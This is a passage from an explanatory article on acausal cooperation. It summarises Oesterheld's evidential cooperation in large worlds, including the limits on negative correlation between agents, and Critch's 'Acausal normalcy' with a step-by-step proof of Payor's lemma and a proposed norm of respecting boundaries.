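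In this kind of cooperation, knowing more about the others can be harmful, whereas trade by mutual prediction needs accurate information about a partner. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who tells each participant, before the participant posts her answer, that 18 of the 19 others will keep the money. Her own choice then gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so if she follows evidential decision theory, she no longer has a reason to give. An agent with updateless decision theory would still give if it would have committed to doing so before hearing the news.

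Contrarians could also undermine cooperation based on similarity, because your decision to help would make them less likely to help. Oesterheld expects few contrarians, since there is little reason for evolution to produce them. There is also a mathematical limit on how much agents' choices can oppose one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. More generally, if cooperation is represented by 1 and defection by 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. For 1,001 agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others add up to at least −0.25 and at most 250.

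This limits the harm from contrarians but doesn't show that the positive correlations are strong. Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody has a general theory of how different agents' decisions correlate. Repeated observation wouldn't measure the relevant connection either, because if two agents always make the same choice, their choices don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. He also considers the objection that we correlate only with near-copies, who would mostly share our values and so have little to trade with us. He doubts this because agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, but a commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thinks there are fairly few suitable partners. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on the idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, says it isn't one of the centre's current priorities.

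Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, rejects the standard picture of civilizations that negotiate through nested simulations. He argues that they could reach agreement more efficiently by writing arguments or proofs about each other, which "naturally avoid stack overflows", failures in which a program keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. His example is Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. By this lemma, if a proof system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x, where □ again means "it is provable that".

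1. The statement x → (□x → x) is a tautology.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable too: □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □x → x.
5. Since the system has now proved □x → x, it can also prove □(□x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

Let x be "everyone follows this norm". The assumption then means that everyone follows the norm if they can prove that a proof of general compliance would lead to general compliance. The lemma's proof, unlike that of Löb's theorem, needs no self-referential sentence. But the lemma applies only to agents that already have this disposition and can establish that the others have it too.

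Critch also considers trades between individual civilizations less important than norms that many civilizations would accept. He suggests that respect for boundaries may be one such norm, because living things everywhere may need something like a cell membrane, a skin or a border. For example, civilizations might agree not to visit each other without consent. He doesn't argue for this suggestion at length. Anyone could look for such norms by ordinary moral reasoning, without predicting a particular distant agent. But Critch stresses that people often break norms they already know, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms.
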